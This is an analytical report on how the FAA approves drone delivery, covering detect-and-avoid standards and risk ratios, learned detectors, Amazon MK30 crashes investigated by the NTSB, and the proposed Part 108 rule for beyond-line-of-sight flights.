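|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | September 2023 | September 2023 | May 2024 |
| Sensor | Radar on the ground | Microphones on the drone | Optical system on the drone |
| What chooses the manoeuvre | The remote pilot | Onboard software | Onboard software |
| Learned detector | None described | Yes | Yes on the MK30, unconfirmed on the MK27-2 |
| Published miss rate | None | None | None |

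### What the conditions ask of the detector

UPS's 95 conditions contain no requirement about the data used to train a detector. This made little difference for a radar, but Zipline's detector is a learned network that listens for aircraft, and its conditions reportedly mirror UPS's. The FAA's training requirements cover only staff. An examiner must evaluate each ground support crew member in seven subjects, including meteorology and the use of checklists.

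Condition 48, the main requirement for the detector, says that UPS must explain how a detection system conforms to the relevant parts of industry standards to get it approved. UPS must also declare that it has tested the system and submit evidence, which should include the specific sets of encounters used in the tests. This evidence is a sound basis for judging a learned detector, because the choice of encounters largely determines what the tests can prove. However, the condition sets no minimum number of encounters and no maximum miss rate. The FAA may also do its own evaluation and field validation, but does not have to.

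The FAA also relies on reports from operators. UPS must report a collision or near collision with a crewed aircraft immediately. It has 24 hours to report any other failure to stay well clear, including the closest distance and any manoeuvre the drone made. These reports could reveal a poor detector, but the detector doesn't record the aircraft it misses. The operator depends on someone else to notice those, such as the other pilot or a person on the ground. A non-cooperative aircraft could pass 1,000 feet from a drone without its pilot or the drone's operator knowing, so the reports probably undercount the most important detection failures.

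UPS must keep an up-to-date list of the ground equipment and software that the drone needs, and follow an FAA-accepted process for software changes. The process must identify changes that could appreciably affect safe operation. The FAA must approve major changes in advance, but UPS can make minor ones without prior approval.

These rules cover what the FAA calls "associated elements", meaning equipment that is not part of the aircraft, such as UPS's radar. A detector on the drone, like Zipline's or Amazon's, comes under the aircraft's approval, which for those companies is a separate exemption under section 44807. If the FAA applied the same test there, a retrained network should count as a major change, because retraining can alter which aircraft the drone detects. An operator might disagree, since retraining can leave the code unchanged.

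### How good a detector has to be

Engineers measure a detect-and-avoid system by its risk ratio, which is the chance of a dangerous encounter when the system is used divided by the chance when it isn't. A ratio of 1 means the system makes no difference, and a ratio of 0 means it prevents every dangerous encounter.

If a drone detects 90 per cent of the aircraft on course for a near collision and avoids 90 per cent of those it detects, its risk ratio is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19. Out of 100 such aircraft, it detects 90 and avoids 81 of them, leaving 19 near collisions.

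ASTM set limits for smaller drones in F3442, its 2020 specification for detect-and-avoid performance. It defines a near collision as two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, and it uses the same well-clear distances as UPS.

| Other aircraft | Highest risk ratio for near collisions | Highest ratio for failing to stay well clear |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcasts its position or has a transponder | 0.18 | 0.40 |
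| Non-cooperative | 0.30 | 0.50 |

The drone in the example, at 0.19, would narrowly fail the near-collision limit for aircraft that broadcast but comfortably pass the limit of 0.30 for those that do not. The second limit is generous, because a drone that avoids 90 per cent of the aircraft it detects needs to detect only 78 per cent of aircraft to meet it.

The example also leaves out the near collisions that the drone causes by manoeuvring. Because of these, a detector with many false alarms can be dangerous even if it misses very little. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 encounters would become near collisions without the system, and that the drone reduces those 100 to 19. If the drone also manoeuvres in 5,000 of the harmless encounters, and one in 500 of those manoeuvres turns a safe pass into a near collision, that adds ten near collisions and raises the risk ratio from 0.19 to 0.29. If one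 manoeuvre in 250 did so, the ratio would be 0.39 and the drone would fail.

A route's safety depends on its traffic as well as on the detector's risk ratio. If drones without any avoidance system would have one near collision in 100,000 flight hours, a ratio of 0.30 reduces that to one in about 333,000. On a route with ten times as much traffic, the rate with the same detector would be one in about 33,000. Choosing a quieter route can prevent as many near collisions as a large improvement in the detector, which is a good reason for the FAA to limit where these drones fly.

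Meeting the ASTM limit also does not prove that a detector is as good as an observer. The risk ratio compares the system with no avoidance at all, whereas UPS had to show that its radar was as safe as the observers it replaced. Observers miss aircraft too, but UPS's comparison is confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how high a standard the observers set.

### What simulated encounters can miss

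No company could arrange enough real near collisions to measure a risk ratio, so engineers simulate thousands of encounters, each with and without the avoidance system, and compare the results. Simulation works well for geometric questions, such as whether a drone that turns right after ten seconds will clear an aircraft approaching from the left, but less well for a learned detector, because engineers have to make some assumption about what it will detect.

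The simplest assumption is that the drone has a fixed chance of detecting an approaching aircraft each time it looks. If that chance is 50 per cent, a drone that gets six independent looks will detect the aircraft 98 per cent of the time. If it then avoids 90 per cent of the aircraft it detects, the risk ratio is 0.11, which meets both ASTM limits. But a camera that misses a white aircraft against a white cloud will probably miss it again a second later. In the worst case, the five extra looks add nothing, so the same detector finds only half of the aircraft and the ratio is 0.55.

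Engineers can avoid this problem by feeding the network real recordings or realistic artificial images, but these may also leave out the conditions that cause it to make errors. Comparing the simulation with flight tests, as Zipline did, is the best check available, but it covers only the aircraft, weather and backgrounds in the hired pilots' flights.

The mix of traffic in simulated encounters is another weak point, because engineers usually base them on recorded flights, and radar records are patchy close to the ground, where the drones fly. The agricultural aviation association told the FAA that its members' aircraft work in the same airspace as UPS's drones. The FAA replied that those pilots could check the notices UPS files.

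Even if the simulation includes crop sprayers, an average result can hide a failure to detect them. Suppose crop sprayers account for 2 per cent of the near collisions the drone must avoid, and it detects none of them. Its overall risk ratio would rise only from 0.19 to about 0.21, well within the limit for non-cooperative aircraft, though the drone would offer crop-spraying pilots no protection. A regulator can catch this by asking for separate results for each type of aircraft. Separate results matter more for a learned detector because its blind spots are hard to predict.

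Finally, a simulation depends on assumptions about how people will behave. UPS's pilot needs time to notice an alert, choose a command and wait for it to reach the drone. The pilot of the other aircraft may see the drone and turn, perhaps in the direction the drone has just selected. Flight tests can measure the UPS pilot's response time fairly well, but they are a less reliable guide to the other pilot's reaction, because pilots hired for a test know that a drone is coming.

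### The arguments over case-by-case approval

Tailored approvals have advantages. They let the FAA accept a radar, microphones and an optical system without first writing a standard that suited all three. The FAA's *PL 117 103 Operations of Unmanned Aircraft Systems Deliveries* (2023), a report to Congress, explains that operators needed several layers of protection because nobody had found a single solution. An exemption lets the FAA set those layers for a particular operation. For example, UPS must avoid schools during opening hours and stay 3 miles from public runways unless it has taken suitable precautions.

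The FAA can also change the conditions of an exemption as it gains experience. After overseeing UPS's pilot training for more than two years, it stopped requiring the company to collect special data on that training. The exemptions for UPS and Zipline were both set to expire in September 2025, which gave the agency a natural point to review them.

But the process is slow and costly. UPS waited almost six months for its amendment, which runs to about 80 pages. In an article on the Israeli company Flytrex, Flying magazine reported that smaller drone firms had had little success getting Part 135 approval.

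Some of the sharpest complaints were about secrecy. UPS submitted its radar results in confidence, and the pilots' union said it could not judge whether the company had reduced the risk enough. The FAA answered that it had reviewed everything, including the confidential data. On 8 June 2023 the FAA refused to extend the comment period, and it received the test results on 11 July, so the critics probably wrote their comments before even the FAA had them.

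UPS and Raytheon may have good reasons to protect the design of their system, but publishing its miss rate would reveal little about that design. The FAA could require companies to publish miss rates, along with the number and type of test encounters. Researchers and pilots who share the airspace could then judge how well the systems perform.

The pilots' union also argued that the FAA should not let companies declare that their own systems meet a standard unless the agency has verified the claim. Condition 48 only partly addresses this objection, because the FAA receives the evidence behind the declaration but further evaluation is optional. The General Aviation Manufacturers Association supported UPS's petition but pointed out that the radar did not count as detect and avoid under DO-365, the main RTCA standard for such systems.

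Case-by-case decisions can also treat similar companies differently. The FAA let Amazon's remote pilots hold a third-class medical certificate but required UPS's to hold a second-class one until UPS asked for the same treatment. The FAA warned in its letter that what it granted UPS "may not be the same for another petitioner". Several critics wanted the FAA to write general rules instead. The FAA described its exemptions as steps towards such rules, and the proposed Part 108 is the result.

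Summary grants are a partial remedy. FreightWaves reports that the FAA approved four different kinds of business, including medical delivery and inspection, so that later applicants could follow an example. This saves time and makes the conditions more consistent. Relying on an earlier approval is reasonable when a second company wants to use the same radar in similar countryside. The case for it is much weaker when the second company uses a different sensor and a learned detector, as Zipline did, because the first company's test results do not show what that detector will miss.

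### Certificate holders in 2026

Five drone operators had received Part 135 certificates by May 2023, according to the FAA's report to Congress. Wing, the first, began with a single-pilot certificate and received a standard one in October 2019, after UPS had become the first drone company with a standard certificate. Amazon started commercial flights in August 2020 with the first certified operation of a drone over 55 pounds, and Zipline followed in June 2022 with the first fixed-wing drone. Causey Aviation Unmanned, which flies with Flytrex, received its certificate in January 2023.

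The FAA's total has since risen to seven, most recently with Drone Express, now called DEXA. Inside Unmanned Systems' *DEXA Achieves FAA Part 135 Certification and S-1 List Approval* reports that the FAA also approved the company's DE-2020 drone under section 44807, so DEXA too can fly without a type certificate.

A certified company still needs approval for the places it flies. To deliver from four sites around Detroit, Amazon needed an amendment to its operations specifications and an environmental review. The FAA began consulting wildlife and heritage agencies in spring 2025 and signed its *Finding of No Significant Impact/Record of Decision* (2026) on 1 May 2026. Each site may make up to 1,000 deliveries a day across 174 square miles (450 square kilometres). Amazon may use only those four sites, and a fifth could require another amendment.

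## The crashes of Amazon's MK30 drone

Amazon did not publish the test data behind the MK30's approval, so the drone's crashes are among the few public sources of information on how it fails. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American accident investigator, has described several of them in detail. Information on the others comes only from short FAA notices, Amazon's statements and people who were nearby.

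| Date | Place | Setting | What happened | Cause, as far as known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 December 2024 | Pendleton, Oregon | Test range | Two drones cut their motors in the air | Wrong altitude reading after a software update (NTSB) |
| 21 February 2025 | Pendleton, Oregon | Test range | A drone hit a cart, rose again and crashed | Failure to keep clear of an obstacle (NTSB) |
| 1 October 2025 | Tolleson, Arizona | Commercial service | Two drones hit the same crane | No probable cause in the NTSB's factual reports |
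| 18 November 2025 | Waco, Texas | Commercial service | A drone hit a cable and landed | Contact with the cable (Amazon) |
| 4 February 2026 | Richardson, Texas | Commercial service | A drone hit an apartment building | Unknown when reported |
| 29 July 2026 | Darlington, England | Commercial service | A drone came down in a garden | Contact with an object (Amazon) |
| 20 November 2026 | Huntington Woods, Michigan | Commercial service | A drone hit a cable and fell on a garage | Contact with the cable (FAA notice) |

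### Two drones that shut down in the air

On 16 December 2024 Amazon was testing new software at its range in Pendleton. Shortly before 10 a.m., a drone dropped its package at a dummy house and flew back to land on an asphalt pad. At 217 feet (66 metres) it cut power to all six propellers, fell and was destroyed. Four minutes later a second drone did the same from 183 feet. These details come from a Bloomberg investigation, which Claims Journal carried as *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025). A fall from 217 feet takes less than four seconds, and the MK30's emergency landing routine needs working motors.

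The NTSB's probable cause, copied in RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, is "an improper altitude indication from a recent software update", which led to the loss of power. Bloomberg reported how this happened. The MK30 measures its height with lidar, a sensor that times the return of laser pulses. According to DroneDJ (2025), the update made the lidar more sensitive, and in rain it falsely indicated that the drone was on the ground. The software then stopped the propellers, as it should after a landing. A more sensitive lidar can detect dark or wet surfaces that return little light, but it also picks up more reflections from raindrops.

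The software update, the wrong altitude and the loss of power are established, but the role of rain is less certain. Bloomberg described a light rain and attributed the explanation to NTSB documents, but FLYING found that the agency's final report recorded no rain in the area that day. Both could be right, because NTSB reports take their weather from a nearby station at a single time, and that reading might miss a light shower over the pad.

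Bloomberg also reported that Amazon had removed a backup used on the earlier MK27, two "squat switches", which are metal prongs under the body that push in when the drone touches the ground. One of Bloomberg's anonymous sources said that the MK27 confirmed a landing only if two of its three sensors (the lidar and the two switches) agreed. Suppose the lidar gives a false landing on one flight in 100 in bad weather, and each switch does so on one flight in 10,000. If the three fail independently, the chance that at least two are wrong together is about 2 × 0.01 × 0.0001, or one in 500,000, compared with one in 100 for the lidar alone.

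Amazon called the report "misleading". Its spokesperson, Kate Kudrna, said it was irresponsible to assume that a replaced system would have prevented a past accident, and that the company had found ways to replicate the removed sensors. She is right that nobody has shown how the MK30 would have behaved with switches. Switches can jam, and Amazon might have changed the voting rule too. But under the old rule, two prongs that had not touched the ground would have outvoted the lidar in any weather. Kudrna also said the company now uses several sensor inputs so that a single errant lidar reading cannot cause an accident, which implies that one could before and supports Bloomberg's main point.

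Amazon kept delivering to customers for a month after the crashes, then paused on 17 January 2025. It said the crashes were not the "primary reason" and cited dust in Arizona, which in "extremely rare cases" could also produce inaccurate altitude data. The causes differed but the faults were similar, so the distinction matters less than Amazon's wording suggests. The FAA approved Amazon's changes, including adjustments to altitude sensing, on 12 March, and deliveries resumed in April.

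Kudrna would not describe how the new altitude system works, and outsiders have no way to check. Rain or dust can affect a camera as well as a lidar, so several inputs may still fail together. If the new system estimates height from camera images with a trained model, the fix has also made landing detection depend on a learned component.

OECD's *Amazon Drone Incident* (2025), an AI-generated entry in the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's list of AI incidents, attributes the original fault to an "AI malfunction". But neither the NTSB's finding nor Bloomberg's account links the shutdowns to a learned component, and software doesn't need one to time a reflection and stop a motor.

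### New software and old evidence

In a statement reproduced by Drone News Africa (2026), Amazon defended the Oregon crashes by saying that its tests are meant "to push our aircraft past their limits". This defence has some merit, because the update failed over an empty range before it could fail over a customer's garden. But a routine return to the landing pad is not an extreme test, and a delivery company would want to fly in light rain.

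The crashes also show that a small change can invalidate earlier evidence. Amazon changed a sensor's sensitivity, which may have meant changing a single number, whereas retraining a network can change millions of weights. UPS's exemption requires FAA approval for major software changes but not minor ones. Under similar rules, an operator could in good faith have classified Amazon's change as minor.

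A worn motor brings down one drone, but a faulty software update may bring down every drone that has received it when the same weather arrives. The second Pendleton drone failed four minutes after the first. An operator can limit the damage by updating a few drones first, but only if the trial includes the conditions that trigger the fault. If it rains on one day in ten, and each day is independent, a week-long trial has a 48 per cent chance of staying dry, and a 30-day trial has a 4 per cent chance. In Arizona, where rain is rarer, even a month might not be enough, so it would be better to test in rain on purpose.

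Other companies have had similar accidents. CHIRP, a British safety reporting programme, describes a drone that hit the ground near a hospital in Coventry while its crew prepared to demonstrate flights beyond the pilot's line of sight. A second pilot's hand controller was still set to "disarm", and a software bug let it cut the motors when the drone came within range. CHIRP also describes a Malloy T005 that was written off after a flight in April 2024 to validate an update to its flight-control software. Neither account mentions a learned component.

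### A drone above and a cart below

On 21 February 2025, during the pause in deliveries, Amazon tested how the MK30 would make an emergency landing with an obstacle underneath it. According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025), staff placed a cart in the delivery area, and another employee flew a small drone above the MK30 while it hovered there. The MK30 detected the other drone and descended, struck the cart and came to rest beside it. Then it made an unplanned vertical ascent, started to oscillate and crashed.

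The NTSB found that the probable cause was the aircraft's failure to maintain clearance from an obstacle, which led to a loss of control. Amazon reported no mechanical fault. The report is good evidence that the MK30 has detected a small drone overhead at least once, but avoiding it led to a collision with something else. The encounter would still count as a success in a risk ratio for encounters with aircraft.

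Of all the MK30 crashes, this one comes closest to involving a learned component, because Amazon says the drone uses machine learning to identify obstacles. The NTSB does not explain whether the perception system missed the cart or detected it and the planning software had the drone descend anyway. More training images might fix a missed detection, but not a fault in how the planning software ranks two dangers. The NTSB also does not explain the second take-off.

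Testing one hazard at a time would not reveal this kind of failure. Testing ten types of approaching aircraft and ten types of ground obstacle individually takes only 20 tests, but there are 100 ways to pair them. Amazon deserves some credit for deliberately testing a pair, and the FAA would learn more from results like these than from another 20 encounters with aircraft where no obstacles are nearby.

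### Two drones and one crane

The Tolleson drones were making commercial flights under Amazon's exemption when they hit a crane about 1.25 miles (2 km) from the depot. NTSB Reports, an independent archive of the agency's records, holds the factual narrative for the first drone, and NTSB Reports has a separate one for the second. Together they give this sequence:

| Time on 1 October 2025 | Event |
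|---|---|
| 05:30 | A mobile crane arrives at a job site |
| About 06:58 | Amazon's ground crews scan the area and find no obstruction |
| 07:30 to 08:00 | Workers erect the crane |
| 09:47:24 | The first drone leaves the depot |
| 09:49:03 | Its data stops at about 200 feet, 150 feet west of the crane |
| 09:56:25 | The second drone leaves the depot |
| 09:58:04 | The second drone starts to descend from about 200 feet |
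| 09:58:08 | Contact ends at about 60 feet, 160 feet east of the crane |

Both batteries caught fire, according to FLYING, but nobody was hurt. The drones left some paint on the crane but caused no structural damage.

The crane operator estimated that the boom reached 197.3 feet and that the drones hit it at 150 to 165 feet, but the first drone's last recorded height was about 200 feet. The operator's estimate may be wrong, or the drone may have dropped after its data stopped. The second drone was flying east and its last position was beyond the crane, which suggests that it was descending because it had already hit the crane, but the NTSB does not say so.

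Amazon's ground crews normally scan the surrounding rooftops twice a day, in the morning and around midday. The crane went up 32 to 62 minutes after the morning scan, as Unmanned Airspace's *NTSB releases preliminary findings into Amazon drone collision with crane* also noted. The first drone hit it about two hours before the next scan was due. This could happen without anyone making a mistake. If the scans are five hours apart, an obstacle that appears at a random time between them stands for an average of two and a half hours before the next scan. With a drone on the route every nine minutes, there would be about 17 flights in that time. Hourly scans would reduce the number to about three.

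Crews can also look for obstacles that are likely to appear. When they made their scan, the crane had been at the site for almost an hour and a half but had not yet been raised. A crew that recorded parked cranes as well as raised ones might have closed the route, if the truck was visible from where they stood. Amazon could also ask builders to report their plans. These measures would catch many cranes, but they depend on outsiders' cooperation and would miss a crane that arrives and goes up between two scans.

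Flying higher is another option. This crane can reach 300.6 feet, so a drone at 200 feet was within its range, but a drone at 345 feet, the MK30's normal altitude for returning to its depot, would have cleared it even at full height. But a higher route brings the drone closer to helicopters and light aircraft, so whether a regulator should ask for more height depends partly on how well the detector works.

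Onboard sensing should have been the last protection against an obstacle that the survey missed. The first drone held its eastward heading until its data stopped, and its published track shows no attempt to avoid the crane. At its cruising speed of 58 knots it covered 98 feet a second, so detecting the boom 500 feet away would have left about five seconds to avoid it. The perception system may have missed the boom, detected it too late or failed to pass the information on. It may not have been designed to watch for fixed obstacles in cruising flight. Amazon's demonstration of the older MK27-2 for FAA inspectors tested it against other aircraft, and a detector that passes such a test may not recognise a crane. The published evidence does not establish that a learned component failed.

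The second crash also raises a question about fleet control. The second drone was still at the depot when the first one's data stopped, and it left on the same route 7 minutes and 22 seconds later. The NTSB does not say whether Amazon's staff knew by then that they had lost a drone. They should have held the second drone if they knew, and otherwise the company needed a faster alarm.

A simple rule could have prevented the second collision without any improvement in perception. When contact with a drone ends unexpectedly, the operator would hold all launches on that route until someone finds out why. The number of needless holds would depend on how often the radio link drops for harmless reasons. If that happened on one flight in 1,000, Amazon's present total of nearly 6,000 flights a day would produce about six short holds a day across its network, which seems a small disruption. Software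 can apply the rule automatically, and a regulator can test it by cutting a drone's link and checking that the depot stops launches on that route.

The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, quoted by FLYING, argued that two crashes into the same obstacle seemed to indicate "a systemic problem". It was right about the fleet, because the first crash should have prevented the second. The second crash adds much less evidence about the detector, because the drones had the same design and met the same boom on the same route within ten minutes. If one failed to detect it, the other probably would too. The NTSB does not report how many other drones passed the crane that morning, or whether any avoided it.

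Amazon paused its flights around Phoenix and said on 2 October that it would resume them the next day, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon to Resume Drone Deliveries Near Phoenix After Crashes* (2025). In two days Amazon could add surveys or change a route, but it could hardly develop and test a better obstacle detector. If the onboard sensing was at fault, the drones probably returned to service with the same weakness.

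### Cables above back gardens

The Waco drone had just delivered a package on 18 November 2025 when it "clipped a thin, overhead internet cable", Amazon told Fox Business (*Amazon investigated by FAA after delivery drone strikes internet cable*). It then made what the company calls a safe contingent landing. FLYING reports some damage to the propellers but no injuries or internet outages. Amazon reported the accident itself and paid for the repair. The FAA opened an inquiry, but the NTSB considered the accident too minor to investigate. Amazon had started commercial service in Waco that month.

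A year later the same kind of collision had a worse outcome. On 20 November 2026 an MK30 delivered a bottle of shampoo to Jim Brennan's garden in Huntington Woods, a suburb of Detroit. *Amazon Drone's Attempt to Deliver Shampoo Goes Horribly Wrong* (Kimmins, 2026) quotes Brennan as saying, "All of a sudden I realized it's under a wire". The drone hit a fibre-optic cable as it climbed and lost a propeller. It came down on a garage roof and became tangled in power lines. The electricity company, DTE, briefly cut power to a nearby home so that workers could remove the drone, according to The Machine Record's *An Amazon Prime Air delivery drone struck a fiber-optic cable*.

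The order of events is slightly uncertain. The FAA's notice, quoted in Slashdot's *Amazon Drone Crashes On Garage After Delivering Shampoo, Draws FAA Probe* (2026), lists the fibre cable, then the garage, then the power lines. In CBS News' *Amazon delivery drone crashes into Huntington Woods home*, DTE says the drone hit the roof after it became tangled in an electric line. The FAA is investigating, and Aviation Week's *Amazon Crash Focuses Attention On Drone Delivery Expansion Plans* reports that the NTSB is too.

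Thin cables are hard for cameras to detect. If a camera has a 90-degree view and an image 2,000 pixels wide, its view at 10 metres is 20 metres across, so each pixel covers one centimetre and a one-centimetre cable is one pixel wide. At 20 metres the cable is half a pixel wide. Amazon's cameras may be sharper, but a cable still fades quickly with distance. Stereo vision also has difficulty with a cable that runs parallel to the line between its two cameras. Every point on the cable looks like the next, so the software cannot match a point in one image with the same point in the other.

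Both drones hit cables while climbing. They had presumably descended past the same height a minute earlier without touching anything, so a clear path existed. Either they drifted sideways before climbing, or they took a different path up, or the cable was so close that a small movement was enough to hit it. If the cause was drift or a different path, Amazon could reduce the risk by making the drone climb along the path it had just descended. This requires accurate positioning, which ordinary code can provide, and the drone would not need to recognise the cable. Staff could also mark cables before the first delivery to an address.

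It is reasonable to suspect that the MK30's learned obstacle detection caused these crashes, and the suspicion is stronger here than for the Oregon shutdowns, but no investigator has confirmed it. The drone may have had no camera pointing at the cable. The two accidents do show that whatever Amazon changed after Waco did not eliminate cable strikes.

The crashes also show the limits of the safe contingent landing. The damaged drone in Waco could still land, but the one in Huntington Woods lost a propeller close to roofs and wires, with little height to recover and few clear places to land. Amazon tests for such failures (FLYING mentions that two of Amazon's drones collided in September 2024 during tests with an engine out), but a contingent landing that works well over an open range may be of little use over a small garden.

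### Richardson and Darlington

An Amazon drone struck the outside of an apartment complex on Routh Creek Parkway in Richardson, a suburb of Dallas, at about 5 p.m. and fell to the pavement. A resident filmed the crash, and Daleo, in *Amazon Drone Suffers Another Crash in Texas*, identifies the drone as an MK30. UAS Vision's *Amazon Delivery Drone Crashes in North Texas* reports that the drone gave off smoke but that firefighters confirmed it had not caught fire. Amazon began its own investigation and arranged repairs. The cause was unknown at the time of the report.

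OECD's *Amazon AI Delivery Drone Crashes Into Texas Apartment Building, Causing Property Damage* (2026) adds a "small grass fire", which conflicts with the firefighters' account. The firefighters are the better source because the entry's text is AI-generated. The entry classifies the crash as an AI incident because the drone makes deliveries autonomously. A crash caused by a broken propeller would also meet that standard, so anyone who counts such entries will overestimate how often learned software has failed.

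An MK30 came down in a garden in the Beaumont Hill area of Darlington, in the north of England, and Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch opened an inquiry. According to Popa (2026), in *Amazon's drone fleet is expanding sixfold in America*, Amazon says that the aircraft worked and that it made contact with an object. This is a narrow view of what it means for a drone to work. An aircraft that relies on its own sensors to avoid obstacles has not done its job if it hits one, even if every motor and computer did what its designers intended.

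The British regulator had allowed Amazon to fly only on weekdays, in daylight and fair weather, with at most ten flights an hour and 100 deliveries a day. Excluding bad weather and darkness makes a crash less likely on any one flight, while the other limits only cap the number of crashes that can happen while investigators look for a cause. By 11 November, 15 weeks after the accident, the regulator had widened the service from about 600 homes to 8,000 (Ingham, 2026, *Amazon drone service reaches 8,000 Darlington homes after CAA approval*).

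### Crashes per flight

There is no good count of flights to compare with the 2025 crashes. In November 2025, FLYING noted that Amazon had not updated its delivery total since passing 100 in 2023. The figures for 2026 are better but still vague. After the Huntington Woods crash, an Amazon spokesperson said the company made nearly 6,000 flights a day and had delivered "hundreds of thousands of packages this year". Scientific American's total of about 16,000 deliveries presumably predates most of this growth.

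If "hundreds of thousands" means 200,000 to 900,000, the three crashes reported in 2026 give a rate of between one in 67,000 deliveries and one in 300,000. At 6,000 flights a day, that would be a crash every 11 to 50 days. Because three is a small number, chance could have made the observed rate higher or lower than the true one. With 200,000 deliveries, the 95 per cent upper bound on the crash rate is one in about 26,000. Any unreported minor accidents would raise the true rate further.

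By the standard of the FAA's flight-hour tests, this is a good record. If an average flight lasts 15 minutes, 200,000 deliveries take 50,000 hours, and three crashes in that time is a rate of 0.00006 crashes per hour. That is a fiftieth of 0.003 per hour, the upper bound from a thousand failure-free hours. Amazon's commercial service has therefore provided far more evidence about the MK30's overall reliability than a test of that length could, although the software has probably changed several times.

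The average does not show how well the drone avoids particular hazards, because most deliveries do not pass a raised crane or end beneath a cable. The number of strikes per 1,000 deliveries near overhead cables would be more useful. Amazon could estimate this from its maps and flight records, and a regulator could ask for it before approving expansion into a suburb with overhead wires.

The number of crashes will also grow with the service unless the crash rate falls. Popa reports that Amazon plans to deliver in nearly 500 American cities and towns by the end of 2026, six times as many as in August. Its goal is 500 million drone deliveries a year by 2030. At the crash rates estimated for 2026, that many deliveries would result in about 1,700 to 7,500 crashes a year.

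## The proposed American rule for routine flights, Part 108

Amazon's goal of 500 million drone deliveries a year would be hard to reach under exemptions the FAA writes for one company at a time. In August 2025, the agency proposed a general rule for BVLOS flights, Part 108, in *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2025). *Drone Beyond Line of Sight Proposed Rule* (Roberson, Inman and Yepez, 2025) lists its main limits as an altitude of 400 feet and a weight of 1,320 pounds (600 kg), including the load. Under the rule, drones could deliver packages, spray crops or survey land, but could not carry people.

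The proposal builds on 70 recommendations from an advisory committee that included Amazon and Wing. Congress ordered the FAA in 2024 to write a permanent rule, according to *Beyond Line of Sight*, an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

### Permits, certificates and the people below

Part 108 would offer operating permits to smaller or lower-risk operators and operating certificates to larger or higher-risk ones, which would face more FAA oversight (Autonomy Global, 2025). The package delivery limits below come mainly from *Part 108 Explained*, a guide to the proposal by the training company Pilot Institute.

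| | Permit | Certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Heaviest drone | 55 pounds (25 kg) | 110 pounds (50 kg) |
| Largest fleet | 100 aircraft | Usually no limit |
| Population below | Category 3 or lower | Higher categories, with extra conditions |
| Duration | 24 months | As long as the operator stays current |

A certificate holder would also need a training programme and a safety management system, which is a documented process for finding and reducing risks.

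Amazon wants the FAA to require a certificate for all package delivery, because it thinks customers' homes need the same protection regardless of fleet size. Its MK30 weighs up to 83 pounds and would need a certificate anyway, so the extra work would fall on competitors with lighter drones. The argument is still fair, because a drone from a fleet of 20 is as dangerous to the person below when it falls as one from a larger fleet.

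The National Business Aviation Association (NBAA, 2025) also objects to using fleet size, but for the opposite reason. In its example, a company that uses 30 drones to inspect towers on its own land could need a certificate because survey permits stop at 25 aircraft. NBAA would judge operators by the complexity of their flights instead. This makes sense for mechanical failures, but fleet size matters when a faulty software update reaches every drone.

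The proposal also divides places into five categories by the number of people nearby. Each category keeps most of the conditions of the one before it and adds another:

| Category | People nearby | Main added condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No group of 10 or more within a mile | Stay 50 feet from bystanders |
| 2 | A group of 10 or more within a mile | No radio links that use unlicensed frequencies |
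| 3 | A group of 25 or more within a mile | Coordinate planned routes with other drones |
| 4 | A group of 100 or more within half a mile | Hold an operating certificate |
| 5 | A group of 2,500 or more within half a mile | Automatically detect and avoid non-cooperative aircraft |

Most suburban deliveries would probably need a certificate, because one school or large apartment building within half a mile could put a route in Category 4. NBAA complains that a single building could also put a rural route in that category, and that the categories ignore the protection people get from being indoors.

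The rule may save less paperwork than its supporters expect. CSIS describes approved operators flying in many environments without seeking FAA approval each time. But NBAA points out that section 108.165 would still require the FAA to approve each operating area, and asks the agency to delete that requirement.

### A supervisor and a coordinator in place of the pilot

Under the exemptions for UPS and Zipline, a pilot in command is responsible for keeping the drone well clear of other aircraft. Part 108 would split the pilot's job between two people. An operations supervisor would have final authority over the safety of all the company's flights, and a flight coordinator would oversee individual flights, possibly several at once. Neither would need a pilot's certificate. The company would train them, and a coordinator would need five hours of supervised experience with the model of drone,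 then five more every 12 months.

Some flights might not have a coordinator. NBAA notes that the operator must designate one only if the manufacturer's operating instructions call for it. Those instructions would also set the number of drones each coordinator may oversee. The company that wrote the software would therefore decide how much human supervision it needs. Amazon, Wing and Zipline design and operate their own drones, so they would save on wages if they decided their software needed less supervision. The FAA could reduce this conflict of interest by accepting only standards that test the decision. For example, a test could measure how quickly a coordinator overseeing 20 drones responds when three of them trigger alarms at the same time.

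Section 108.810, on "simplified user interaction", would limit the coordinator's control over the aircraft. Pilot Institute explains that the drone's own systems would have to keep it stable in bad weather or after an equipment failure. The Chinese drone maker DJI complains in *Part 108 can unlock BVLOS. Let's make sure it works for everyone* that the FAA would accept only highly automated drones, whereas people fly most of today's drones by hand. A coordinator who noticed a cable that the drone had not detected could probably order the drone to stop, but might not be able to steer it around the cable.

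None of this automation has to use machine learning. Ordinary code can hold a drone steady in a gust and follow a planned route.

### From an industry standard to a declaration

The FAA would also replace the type certificate with a lighter approval called "airworthiness acceptance". FLYING's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal* and Crowell & Moring's *Landmark Proposed Rule May Open American Skies to Expanded Commercial Drone Deployments* describe parts of the process, which has four steps:

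1. An industry body, such as ASTM, writes a standard with tests for some part of the drone's design or performance.
2. The FAA reviews the standard and decides whether to accept it as a means of compliance with the rule.
3. The manufacturer tests its drone against the accepted standard, sets operating limits and writes maintenance instructions.
4. The manufacturer submits a declaration of compliance, in which it states that the design meets the requirements. If the FAA accepts the declaration, the design has airworthiness acceptance.

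The manufacturer would also have to test and inspect each drone it builds, keep flight data for at least two years and give the FAA access to its facilities and records. Only companies in the United States, or in countries with a suitable airworthiness agreement, could apply. According to Pilot Institute, this would exclude DJI.

If the FAA accepted ASTM's F3442 standard for detecting aircraft, a manufacturer with a learned detector would simulate encounters with non-cooperative aircraft, compare the results with test flights and calculate a risk ratio. If the ratio for near collisions was, for example, 0.25, below the limit of 0.30, the manufacturer could declare that the detector complied. The FAA could ask for the data behind that figure but would not have to repeat the tests.

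The manufacturer would therefore do most of the checking of a learned detector, using a pass mark set by an industry committee. The FAA's most important decision would be whether to accept the standard at the second step, because a weak standard would let through every weak detector that met it, while a mistake in one exemption affects one company.

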